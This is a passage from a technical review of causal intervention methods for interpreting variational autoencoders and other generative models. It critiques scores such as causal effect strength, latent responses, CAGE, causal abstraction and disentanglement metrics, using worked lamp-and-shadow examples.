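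In the follow-up paper *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found mediation ratios near 1 at every layer of fully connected encoders, as expected for a chain of layers. They suggest that convolutions explain the earlier pattern, but ratios near 1 would also be expected for a chain of convolutional layers.

### Strength, specificity and modularity

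Roy turns these interventions into three main scores. Write $D$ for the decoder, $z$ for a photograph's codes and $\tilde z_i$ for the same vector with code $i$ set to another value. Causal Effect Strength (CES) is the average distance between the two decoded pictures:

$$\text{CES}(i)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|D(z)-D(\tilde z_i)\|_2\big].$$

The average covers photographs and values from −3 to 3, a range that Roy and colleagues rescaled to each code's own spread in 2026.

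The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in the pixels. Changing 100 pixels by 1 gives a distance of 10, and changing all 4,096 pixels of a 64-by-64 image by 0.16 gives 10.24. A pendulum that swings a long way and a wall that becomes slightly brighter can therefore have equal CES, a limitation that Roy and colleagues acknowledge.

Intervention specificity measures how concentrated the change is. Square the change in each pixel and divide by the total, which gives a distribution $p_i$ over the picture. With $H$ for entropy and a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero,

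$$S(i)=\frac{1}{H(p_i)+\epsilon}.$$

With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 100 pixels scores about 0.22, and one spread over 1,000 pixels scores about 0.14. Specificity depends on how many pixels change, not how many attributes, so it does not test claim 2, that the code changes only one attribute. A code that changes only the colour of the wall affects most of the picture, so it scores lower than a code that moves both a small lamp and a small shadow.

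Circuit modularity returns to the input edits. Change $K$ factors one at a time, and let $\Delta a_i$ be the list of changes that factor $i$ causes in the units of a layer. With $\rho$ for correlation,

$$M=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\rho(\Delta a_i,\Delta a_j)\big|.$$

Modularity is 0 if all factors produce perfectly correlated patterns of change and 1 if the patterns are uncorrelated. If each factor moved exactly one of ten codes by the same amount, the score would be 0.89, because patterns that don't overlap have a slight negative correlation.

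Two results make it doubtful that modularity reflects the meaning of codes. On dSprites, the β-VAE had the best DCI score of the six architectures but the lowest modularity, 0.001. Under the formula above, edits to shape and position must have shifted its codes in almost the same pattern, which is hard to reconcile with good disentanglement. On CelebA, DIP-VAE-II had the highest modularity, 0.676, but a lower DCI score than an ordinary VAE. To explain the CelebA result, Roy and colleagues suggest that separate circuits can each encode a mixture of correlated attributes.

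A fourth score, for how many factors a unit responds to, has a more basic problem. If $R(n,f)$ is the size of unit $n$'s response to factor $f$, and there are $|F|$ factors, the score is

$$PS(n)=|F|\,\frac{\sum_f R(n,f)^2}{\big(\sum_f R(n,f)\big)^2}.$$

Roy says a unit that responds to a single factor scores 1. But under the formula, such a unit scores $|F|$, and a unit that responds equally to every factor scores 1. The formula can't give a score below 1, yet Roy's first version reports averages between 0.49 and 0.84 for the codes. The expanded version reports scores of about 1 in every model, and Roy and colleagues take this to mean that each unit responds to one factor. If they used the formula as printed, the scores mean that every unit responds equally to all factors.

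### Ninety trained models

Roy and colleagues trained six architectures on five data sets with three random seeds each, which makes 90 runs. Besides an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with $\beta=4$, they used:

- FactorVAE, which trains an extra network to detect dependence among the codes and penalises it;
- β-TC-VAE, which splits the KL term into three parts so that each can have its own weight;
- DIP-VAE-II, which penalises covariance between codes;
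- VQ-VAE, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned vectors.

The data sets were dSprites, 3DShapes (which Träuble and colleagues call Shapes3D), MPI3D, CelebA and SmallNORB (a small set of greyscale pictures of objects). Each continuous VAE had ten codes. The table shows average scores for the two data sets on which β-VAE improved disentanglement.

| | DCI, dSprites | CES, dSprites | DCI, 3DShapes | CES, 3DShapes |
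|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.100 | 8.23 | 0.669 | 22.85 |
| β-VAE | 0.305 | 5.02 | 0.805 | 18.84 |
| FactorVAE | 0.104 | 7.69 | 0.749 | 21.34 |
| β-TC-VAE | 0.090 | 8.23 | 0.681 | 22.88 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.171 | 7.88 | 0.867 | 19.51 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.075 | 0.17 | 0.424 | 9.42 |

Their main claim is that CES and disentanglement trade off against each other. A heavy KL term suppresses some codes, which lowers the average CES, and makes the remaining codes specialise, which raises DCI. Leaving out VQ-VAE, they report correlations between CES and DCI of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. On CelebA and SmallNORB the correlations were positive, at 0.18 and 0.49, and far from significant. They couldn't test MPI3D because dead codes produced infinite DCI scores. In the conclusion, they nevertheless claim the trade-off for all five data sets.

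Even the two significant correlations are based on very few data points, one per architecture. Without β-VAE, the correlation on dSprites weakens to −0.42. On 3DShapes, the reported −0.98 matches the published averages only if DIP-VAE-II is omitted. Including it gives −0.92. Roy's first version, which compared three architectures, had the opposite pattern. FactorVAE had the highest CES and the best disentanglement score, and β-VAE had the lowest of both.

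#### Two names for one objective

Two of the points in those correlations are probably the same model. β-TC-VAE relies on an identity for the average KL term. With $q(z)$ for the encoder's distribution averaged over all pictures,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The first part is the information the codes carry about the picture, the second is the dependence among the codes, and the third is each code's distance from its prior. The method normally gives extra weight to the second part. Roy and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the parts add up to the ordinary KL term and the objective matches an ordinary VAE's, apart from sampling noise in the estimates.

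The results fit this explanation. The two models had nearly equal CES values, 8.234 and 8.231 on dSprites and 22.879 and 22.848 on 3DShapes. In 2026, Roy and colleagues raised the weight on dependence to 6, and the models' scores differed more clearly. On dSprites, CES measured on the new scale was 0.124 for β-TC-VAE and 0.168 for the ordinary VAE.

The 90 runs therefore compare five objectives, not six. Roy and colleagues also list β-TC-VAE as the best model on SmallNORB and credit its split KL term, but its DCI of 0.268 is the same as the ordinary VAE's.

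#### Varying β

The trade-off has better support from an experiment that changed only β. Roy and colleagues trained β-VAEs on dSprites with one random seed:

| β | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.471 | 0.384 | 0.573 |
| CES | 8.12 | 7.03 | 4.76 | 3.67 | 3.07 |

CES falls at every step, and DCI mostly rises. The paper attributes the dip in DCI at $\beta=8$ to a conflict between keeping codes and suppressing them. A simpler explanation is that DCI at $\beta=4$ was high by chance, since this seed gave the best of the three scores there and their average was 0.305. The same experiment on FactorVAE showed no trade-off. DCI stayed between 0.130 and 0.138 and CES barely changed when its penalty was multiplied by eight.

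Lower CES under a heavy KL term also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer codes matter. A heavier term makes reconstructions worse, and a decoder that outputs roughly the same blur for every image will respond weakly to any code. In their 2026 experiments, Roy and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between CES and reconstruction error, although they regard poor reconstruction as part of the mechanism rather than a confound.

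Roy and colleagues also claim that β-VAE improves disentanglement when the data have fewer than about half as many factors as the model has codes, and reduces it when the number of factors approaches the number of codes. Results on dSprites (five factors), 3DShapes (six), MPI3D (seven) and CelebA (ten) fit this pattern. SmallNORB is an exception, since it has only five factors but β-VAE lowered its DCI from 0.268 to 0.223. The small size of the data set may be responsible, as Roy and colleagues suggest, but then the number of factors does not fully explain the effect of β-VAE.

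They support this account by counting the codes with CES above 1, and find that β-VAE uses only eight of its ten codes on MPI3D and seven on SmallNORB. But CES depends on how much the images in a data set vary. A threshold of 1 is about 4% of an ordinary VAE's average CES on 3DShapes and about 29% on SmallNORB, so the counts are not comparable across data sets.

#### Discrete codes

VQ-VAE shows a limit of continuous interventions. The network replaces a slightly changed code with the nearest codebook entry, which may well be the entry it would have used anyway, and then the picture stays the same. On dSprites, the average CES was 0.17 and only one of ten dimensions scored above 1, even though VQ-VAE reconstructed the pictures better than any other model.

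A low CES therefore doesn't establish that a discrete code is unimportant. Roy and colleagues propose swapping one codebook entry for another, which would be a more sensible intervention, but they leave this for future work. They also overstate the result by describing CES as nearly zero on every data set. It was 9.42 on 3DShapes and 1.82 on SmallNORB, where β-VAE scored 2.37.

The study is a preprint, and the 2026 follow-up comes from the same group, so it doesn't count as an independent replication. Repeating the study would take little compute, since all of it ran in about 22 hours on a single graphics processor, and Roy and colleagues give a public address for their code. Until somebody does, the framework is more useful for running experiments on one's own VAE than for drawing general conclusions about architectures.

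### Decoding a changed code and encoding it again

A latent sweep holds the other codes fixed, so it can't reveal whether they depend on the code being moved. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, solve this by passing the decoded picture through the encoder again. Their method, called latent responses, has three steps:

1. Draw a vector $z$ from the prior, decode it and encode the resulting picture. Call the new codes $h(z)$.
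2. Replace code $j$ in the original vector with a new random value, giving $\tilde z^{(j)}$, then decode and encode as before to get $h(\tilde z^{(j)})$.
3. Compare the two results code by code.

The second encoding removes differences that don't affect the picture. During training, the encoder adds noise to its codes and the decoder must still reconstruct the same photograph, so it learns to ignore small shifts in the code. If a change to the code remains after decoding and re-encoding, it must have altered the picture in a way that the encoder can detect.

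Leeb and colleagues collect the results in a matrix:

$$M_{jk}^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|h_k(\tilde z^{(j)})-h_k(z)\big|^2\Big].$$

The diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ is 0 for a dead code. It approaches 1 for a code that the encoder recovers exactly, because the squared difference between two independent standard Gaussian draws averages 2. The other entries measure how much changing code $j$ alters the new value of code $k$.

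For example, suppose two codes hold the cosine and sine of an object's angle, so the codes of every real picture lie on the unit circle. Setting the second code to 1 at the point $(1,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is off the circle and corresponds to no angle. If decoding and re-encoding returns it to the nearest point on the circle, the result is about $(0.71,0.71)$, so intervening on the second code has also lowered the first from 1 to 0.71. The reverse intervention has the same effect, so $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$ are both positive. Leeb and colleagues recommend treating such a pair as one variable.

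A β-VAE with $\beta=4$ and 24 codes, trained on 3DShapes, gave a similar result. Two of its codes together controlled the floor colour, and plotting one against the other showed ten clusters, one for each colour. The colour matches the pair rather than either code alone, so claim 3 could hold for the pair as a block.

When the responses are unequal, Leeb and colleagues draw an arrow. In the same model, changing code 20 had a substantial effect on code 4, but changing code 4 had little effect on code 20. They conclude that code 20 is a cause of code 4 in the process the VAE has learned. This corrected a misreading of the DCI results. The regressor used code 4 to predict the object's size, but interventions indicated that code 20 controlled the size and code 4 was only correlated with it.

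#### Adding labels

If the true factors are known, the method can also measure which factor each code controls. Leeb and colleagues take pictures that are identical except for one factor, encode them, and draw the replacement values for each code from that group only. A code that carries no information about the factor hardly varies within the group, so replacing its value has almost no effect. With $M^*_{cj}$ for the response of code $j$ when only factor $c$ varies, their Causal Disentanglement Score is

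$$\text{CDS}=\frac{\sum_j\max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j}M^*_{cj}},$$

which they then rescale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four factors, and a model's only active code has a response of 0.9 for the lamp, 0.3 for the pendulum and 0 for the others. The ratio is $0.9/1.2=0.75$, and a linear rescaling from the minimum of 0.25 gives 0.67.

On 3DShapes with 24 codes, raising β from 1 to 8 increased CDS from 0.52 to 0.78 and DCI from 0.49 to 0.73. CDS was higher than DCI in all eight models that Leeb and colleagues tested. They suspect that DCI penalises codes for correlations that have no effect on the output. Codes 4 and 20 fit this explanation, but the consistently higher scores don't necessarily mean that CDS is more accurate.

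#### What the arrows depend on

The arrows describe the decoder and encoder working together. An ordinary VAE has no connections among its codes, so changing one code can affect the others only when the encoder encodes the new picture. An arrow could therefore be an encoder error, most likely when the intervention produces a picture unlike any in the training data. Leeb and colleagues include this error in their derivation and argue that one may ignore it if the model reconstructs pictures faithfully across the whole range of codes. It is worth checking that condition before trusting an arrow.

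The displacement $h(z)-z$ roughly indicates how far a vector lies from the codes of real pictures, so it helps locate the risky regions. Leeb and colleagues used it to choose paths between pairs of pictures. For one pair, a straight line through the code space produced blurry, unrealistic walls, and the pictures along the path chosen with the displacement map looked much better. A latent sweep also follows a straight line, so it can have the same problem.

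The method finds dependencies among codes without labels and applies to almost any VAE. It works best when the information already lies along individual codes, because it changes one code at a time. Most of the experiments used synthetic images designed for disentanglement research.

### Reading arrows between attributes

Often the attributes that people care about don't correspond to single codes at all. The method of Bose and colleagues, called CAGE, looks for directions in the code space instead. It takes a trained generator and two binary attributes, such as gender and moustache in pictures of faces, and estimates which of them causes the other *in the generator*:

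1. Encode a set of labelled pictures, and train a linear classifier on the codes for each attribute.
2. Draw new vectors from the generator's prior.
3. For attribute $a$, move each vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, once towards $a=1$ and once towards $a=0$.
4. Use the other classifier to estimate how much attribute $b$ changes. It can examine either the moved vector or the picture decoded from it.
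5. Repeat with $a$ and $b$ exchanged, and compare the sizes of the two effects.

The average effect of $a$ on $b$ is

$$\tau(a\to b)=\mathbb{E}\big[b\,|\,do(a=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[b\,|\,do(a=0)\big],$$

where $b$ stands for the classifier's probability. If $|\tau(a\to b)|$ exceeds $|\tau(b\to a)|$, then $a$ counts as the cause. Bose and colleagues check significance by repeating the procedure with shuffled labels, which amounts to moving the vectors in random directions.

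The CAGE paper presents its method for VAEs, with the encoder's mean as the code vector, and for other generators, but its reported experiments use normalizing flows and StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. One test used a flow trained on handwritten digits in which thicker strokes caused greater brightness. CAGE recovered the correct causal direction, but the edited images were less convincing. When CAGE made a digit thinner, the flow kept the average brightness constant by lighting up the background, whereas a thinner digit would have been dimmer in the process that produced the data.

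On faces, CAGE inferred that gender affects whether StyleGAN2 generates a face with a moustache, a goatee or blond hair. By intervening, it found no causal relation between gender and smiling, although the two were correlated: 36% of the generated women smiled, compared with 10% of the men. The reliability of these results depends on the linear classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 90% for gender to 65% for a pointy nose.

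Bose and colleagues also asked people which edited faces looked more realistic, collecting 300 judgements for each pair of attributes. When both edits started from the same face, people preferred changing the inferred cause (gender) to changing the effect (moustache) in 231 of the 300 judgements. When the edits started from different faces and had to produce the same combination of attributes, people preferred changing the cause in only 51. For gender and goatee, the figures were 254 and 91. Knowing the direction of the arrow can therefore help someone choose an edit. But the ratings might also reflect which attributes StyleGAN2 edits cleanly, so they are weak evidence that the arrow is correct.

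#### Where the asymmetry comes from

A more serious problem is that the published algorithm applies the second classifier directly to the moved vector, so the decoder never generates the edited image. Moving the vector one unit perpendicular to the first boundary shifts it relative to the second boundary by the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries' normals. The shift is the same if the attributes are exchanged.

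The classifiers can still produce an apparent causal arrow. Suppose the cosine between the gender and moustache directions is 0.5, and a vector lies on both classifiers' boundaries. If the moustache classifier has a slope of 4, moving the vector one unit each way along the gender direction changes the probability of a moustache from 0.12 to 0.88. If the gender classifier has a slope of 1, moving it the same distance along the moustache direction changes the probability of being male only from 0.38 to 0.62. Gender appears to be the cause because its effect is 0.76, compared with 0.24 for moustache. Swapping the two slopes reverses the arrow without changing the generator.

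A classifier's slope depends on how cleanly the codes separate the labels and on how the classifier was trained, and neither has much to do with causal direction. Shuffling the labels doesn't solve this problem, because it only tests whether two directions are related at all. Classifying the decoded pictures is safer, because the consequences of each edit then have to appear in the generated picture, but a difference in the classifiers' sensitivity could still affect the comparison.

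According to CAGE, baldness causes age in StyleGAN2. Making a face balder made it look considerably older, while making it older had a smaller effect on baldness. Bose and colleagues note that this contradicts biology, but they don't count it as a failure because they claim only to describe the generator, which may have learned relationships quite different from those that produced its training data.

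## What interventions on the decoder say about the world

A VAE, like StyleGAN2, can differ from the process that produced its data. A latent sweep is a real experiment on the decoder, but most people run one to learn about the lamps and shadows in the photographed scene. Many other decoders would have fitted the photographs equally well, so the sweep's result applies to the scene only if all of those decoders would produce the same result.

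### Equal effects, opposite arrows

Here is our own calculation of CES, the average effect of changing one code, for the lamp and shadow. In the true model the lamp moves the shadow with strength 0.8, and in the reversed model the shadow moves the lamp. Suppose the decoder preserves distances, so that moving the lamp by $a$ and the shadow by $b$ changes the picture by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. In the true model, raising $U_1$ by 1 moves the lamp by 1 and the shadow by 0.8, so its squared effect is $1+0.64=1.64$. Raising $U_2$ by 1 moves only the shadow, by 0.6, so its squared effect is 0.36.

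| Codes | Squared effects | Effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise terms of the true model, $U_1$ and $U_2$ | 1.64, 0.36 | 1.28, 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Noise terms of the reversed model, $V_1$ and $V_2$ | 0.36, 1.64 | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.94 |
| The $U$s turned through 45 degrees | 1.48, 0.52 | 1.22, 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Codes proportional to $Z_1+Z_2$ and $Z_1-Z_2$ | 1.80, 0.20 | 1.34, 0.45 | 0.89 |

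For a sweep from −3 to 3, CES is about 1.67 times the effect of each code. The true and reversed models therefore have the same two CES values and the same average, so we can't use either to determine the direction of the arrow. The results match because swapping the names of the lamp and the shadow turns one model into the other, and the distance between two pictures doesn't depend on names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two simplest explanations, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

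Real decoders don't preserve distances, but this doesn't help. If the lamp is large enough that its movements count double, the squared effects are 4.64 and 0.36 for the $U$s, and 1.44 and 3.56 for the $V$s. The two models now have different CES values, but these values would swap if the shadow's movements counted double instead, so the difference depends on how large the objects appear in the picture.

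The squared effects add up to 2 in every row of the table because their sum is the total variance of the photographs. This variance is a fact about the world, but it can be calculated from the photographs without training a VAE. The average of the unsquared effects varies slightly as the codes rotate, from 0.89 to 1. The lowest average comes from the sum and difference codes that ordinary encoders favour, not from either causal model.

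### How far to move a code

Even as a measurement of the decoder, CES depends on the range of the sweep. If the encoder only ever gives a code values between −0.3 and 0.3, then setting it to 3 shows how the decoder extrapolates, and training put no constraint on that. In their 2026 study, Roy and colleagues replaced the fixed range from −3 to 3 with one scaled to each code:

$$\text{CES}_{\text{cal}}(j)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{51}\sum_t\frac1n\big\|D(\mu+t\,\sigma_j^{\text{eff}}e_j)-D(\mu)\big\|_1\Big].$$

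Here $t$ takes 51 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $e_j$ restricts the change to code $j$. The scale $\sigma_j^{\text{eff}}$ is either the spread of the encoder's means across the data or the typical standard deviation the encoder gives for a single input, whichever is larger.

If the decoder is roughly linear, the calibrated score equals the fixed-range score multiplied by $\sigma_j^{\text{eff}}$. A fixed sweep of a code with $\sigma_j^{\text{eff}}=0.1$ would therefore overstate its effect tenfold. Roy and colleagues say that a fixed sweep would test a code with variance 0.01 at 300 standard deviations from its mean. The correct figure is 30, since the standard deviation is 0.1, but that is still far outside the range the decoder was trained on.

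They also say that values near 0.1 are common under a strong KL term, which is doubtful. Multiplying a code by a constant and dividing by the same constant in the decoder's first layer leaves the reconstructions unchanged, so training can adjust the constant to minimize the KL term. By the KL formula, the minimum occurs when the variance of the means and the average variance of the encoder's noise add up to 1. The larger of the two is then at least 0.5, and $\sigma_j^{\text{eff}}$ lies between roughly 0.71 and 1. For a dead code it is 1. In a well-trained VAE, the correction should therefore be at most a factor of about 1.4, and a much larger one would suggest a problem in training.

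Calibration also leaves much of the sweep at unusual code values. A third of the values of $t$ lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, where a Gaussian code falls less than 5% of the time. The formula centres the sweep on the picture's own code, so a picture with a code of 2 and a scale of 1 is tested at values up to 5.

Setting neurons to zero can change a model's output without showing that they carry information about the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations had a typical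 size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero changed them by about 20 times their usual variation. The model relied on a nearly constant signal, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carried anything specific to the question.

When the true factors are correlated, a sweep can keep each code within its usual range and still produce a combination far from the data. Suppose a VAE trained with labels has codes equal to the lamp's and the shadow's positions, with correlation 0.8. A sweep can set the lamp to 2 and the shadow to −2. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the pair lies 6.3 standard deviations from the centre of the data, compared with 2.1 for the pair (2, 2). Sweeping one code at a time is therefore riskier when the codes match correlated factors well than when they are independent mixtures of those factors.

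Keeping to familiar combinations would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out some of the interventions people care about. For example, blocking the shadow and painting a stripe somewhere else produces the sort of scene that ordinary photographs don't contain, so the decoder has to extrapolate to draw it. Träuble and colleagues found that decoders could sometimes reconstruct combinations missing from their training data, but a sweep alone can't show whether the extrapolation has worked.

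### CES and reconstruction error

Roy and colleagues used calibrated CES to study 75 models. They trained five architectures with three seeds each on dSprites and on four tabular data sets on personal income, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine quality. The table compares the ordinary VAE with β-VAE at $\beta=4$.

| Data set | CES, ordinary VAE | CES, β-VAE | Error, ordinary VAE | Error, β-VAE |
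|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the income data, changing any code of the β-VAE had almost no effect. Its reconstruction error also differed by no more than 0.001 across the three runs, as one would expect if the decoder returned the same record for every input.

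The lamp and shadow example suggests why CES and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.886 across the 75 models. In a linear model that reconstructs as well as it can, the squared effects of independent codes add up to the variance that the reconstructions capture, and the error is the remaining variance. The data fix the total, so one must fall as the other rises. The relation is only approximate here, because calibrated CES averages absolute changes instead of squared ones and real decoders aren't linear. Still, we should expect a strong negative correlation even if CES contains no other information about how a model works.

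Roy and colleagues defend CES using the credit data, where three architectures had reconstruction errors of about 0.25 but different CES values: 0.183 for DIP-VAE-II, 0.160 for the ordinary VAE and 0.157 for FactorVAE. The differences are small, but they are fair evidence that CES doesn't simply measure reconstruction error.

Their argument from dSprites is weaker. They say that reconstruction errors on dSprites were similar across architectures, yet CES still differed and accounted for nine of the eleven significant differences between architectures. But those significance tests pooled all five data sets. On dSprites alone, the published averages for the five architectures still give a correlation of about −0.85. Their best argument is that the ranking of architectures by CES held after a statistical correction for reconstruction error, though the differences were smaller. They sensibly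 recommend reporting reconstruction error alongside CES.

A large effect on the output also didn't make the codes more useful. CES had a correlation of −0.28 with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the codes. Intervention specificity did better, correlating at 0.46 with another measure of classification performance, the area under the curve. Both correlations pool five data sets of different difficulty, so they may reflect differences between the data sets more than differences between the models.

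### Scores that depend on their definitions

Other results from the same framework depend less on what the models learned. For example, any chain of layers would produce the mediation ratios near 1 in the 2026 study, even with random weights. Roy and colleagues recognise this structural cause and recommend encoders with parallel paths for such experiments.

Patching whole layers has the same difficulty. Overwriting any complete layer with its activations for a second input makes the encoder output that input's codes. The study defines a layer's direct contribution as the effect of patching it minus the effect of patching the next one. In a simple chain, this definition attributes the whole effect to the last layer, whatever the network has learned.

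Modularity, which is meant to measure whether different groups of features affect different codes, is also less informative than it looks. The abstract reports that modularity was about 50% lower for tabular data than for images. But the averages in the body of the paper are 0.092 for tabular data and 0.125 for images, a difference of 26%, and β-VAE had higher modularity on tabular data. Assigning features to groups at random only reduced average modularity from 0.099 to 0.080, so about four fifths of the score did not depend on whether the features in a group belonged together.

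The largest change was in the earlier study of 90 image models. Roy and colleagues first reported that between 27% and 59% of units responded to a single factor, but the expanded version reported 100%. They attribute the increase to measuring differences in CES instead of differences in a unit's activation. But the definition of CES does not include any true factor, so the calculation may have given each code the same value for every factor. The 100% would then be an artefact of the definition.

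### Several explanations of one network

Better measurements wouldn't remove every ambiguity, because one network can have several causal explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by exhaustively searching a small network with two hidden layers of three units. The network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent interpretations as a circuit of logic gates.

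Méloux and colleagues also started with two candidate algorithms and then looked for places in the network where the algorithms' intermediate steps might be. They found 159 placements, some for each algorithm, for which overwriting the network's units always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Fewer than 2% of the other small networks they tested had exactly one such placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. They acknowledge that these are toy networks but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why.

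Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in pretrained language models, using riddles such as one whose answer is the villain of *The Lion King*. Overwriting all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer to some of the riddles. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 such riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. The test works as follows:

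1. Apply an invertible map to a layer's activations, and assign some of the resulting coordinates to a variable in the algorithm.
2. Run the network on one input, but replace those coordinates with their values for a second input.
3. Make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs agree.

If the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task passes this test on every network that solves it, under assumptions that include each layer preserving all information about the input. In experiments, flexible maps achieved 100% agreement even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues prove only that a suitable map exists, and they compare such a map to extreme overfitting. However, they scored their trained maps on held-out examples, so overfitting to particular examples doesn't explain the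 experimental result.

Requiring the map to be linear avoids the general problem. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only after a language model had learned the task. But the restriction doesn't help with the lamp and shadow, because the map from the $U$s to the $V$s is a rotation, which is linear. In a trained decoder with the $U$s as its codes, replacing $U_1$ with its value from another photograph changes the lamp and shadow as the true model predicts. Replacing $V_2=0.8U_1+0.6U_2$ while keeping $V_1$ fixed changes them as the reversed model predicts. The same decoder passes the test perfectly for two algorithms with opposite causal arrows.

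### When the network is the thing to explain

None of this matters much to someone asking about the network itself. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation needn't be unique if it allows accurate predictions and control. Someone who wants to brighten the wall in a picture can use any code that does so reliably, even if another explanation of the decoder would work equally well.

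The case is stronger still when the subject of the explanation is another trained model. O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, trained VAEs to show which features of a picture affect a classifier's output. They divided the codes into a group $a$ that should influence the output $Y$ and a group $b$ that should describe the rest of the picture. Their training objective was

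$$\max_g\; I(a;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(a,b)),\,p(X)\big),$$

where $g$ is the decoder, $I$ measures how much information the first group carries about the classifier's output, and $\mathcal{D}$ rewards generated pictures for resembling the data. Without $\mathcal{D}$, the codes might explain the classifier through pictures that never occur.

For a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, they used one code in the first group and seven in the second. Sweeping the single code turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's answer. Sweeping the others changed features such as stroke thickness and slant without changing the classifier's answer. On pictures of clothing, they replaced one code at a time with a random value. Accuracy fell substantially for codes in the first group and hardly at all for codes in the second.

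Here the intervention acts on the system that the claim is about. The codes determine the picture and the picture determines the classifier's output, so an experimenter can run the whole chain. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues deliberately explain the classifier's output and not the true class of the picture. Suppose a classifier for the pendulum's angle relies on the shadow. Moving only the pendulum in the picture would not change the classifier's output, but moving only the shadow would. This would be a correct and useful finding about the classifier, even though moving a real shadow does nothing to a real pendulum.

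The approach still involves modelling choices. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that mutual information, normally a measure of association, equals causal influence here because the model makes the codes independent. If the first group has two codes, rotating them into each other leaves both parts of the objective unchanged, so the method can separate relevant codes from irrelevant ones but doesn't determine what each relevant code means. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated in experiments on networks. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate normally dormant pathways.

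Sweeps can also refute claims about a VAE. If a code has no effect on the picture anywhere in its normal range, it fails claim 1, that changing the code changes the output. If sweeping the pendulum's code also changes the wall's colour, the code fails claim 2, that it changes only one attribute. One clear counterexample is enough, however many other decoders would have fitted the photographs, because both claims concern this decoder. But the counterexample should come from within the range of the training data, and a change to a discrete code must be large enough to select a different codebook entry.

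As the example of $U_1$ showed, a code can match one true factor (claim 3) even if sweeping it moves two attributes. Claim 4 is that arrows among the codes predict the effects of interventions in the world, and a decoder can supply only the prediction. With the $V$s as codes and an arrow from shadow to lamp, the model predicts that moving the shadow by 1 will move the lamp by 0.8. Testing this requires moving the real shadow and seeing whether the lamp moves.

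## Measuring whether a code matches a real variable

Claim 3, that a code matches one true factor up to rescaling, is about a real lamp or pendulum, so an experiment on the decoder alone can't test it. One can compute CES, for example, without knowing where any lamp was. Researchers usually test the claim by scoring how well codes match measured true factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine on $R^2$ and two on DCI. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC and $R^2$.

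### Three scores and one correlation

*CausalVerse* (2025), a set of simulated benchmarks, describes the usual way to calculate MCC, which is to compute the absolute correlation between every true factor and every code, find the one-to-one matching with the largest total, and average the matched values. Ordinary correlation penalises nonlinear rescaling, so a code equal to the cube of a Gaussian factor has a correlation of only 0.77 with it. Rank correlation solves this problem.

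$R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the codes explains. DCI also starts from regressions.

The table below shows our own calculation of the three scores for the lamp's position $Z_1$ and the shadow's position $Z_2$, assuming unlimited data and linear regression. We scaled the codes to equal variance and used the sizes of the coefficients as DCI's measure of importance. $R^2$ is the average over both factors. In each cell, the first number is for independent factors and the second is for factors with a correlation of 0.8.

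| Codes | MCC | $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $Z_1+0.5Z_2$ and $Z_2+0.5Z_1$ | 0.89, 0.98 | 1, 1 | 0.08, 0.08 |
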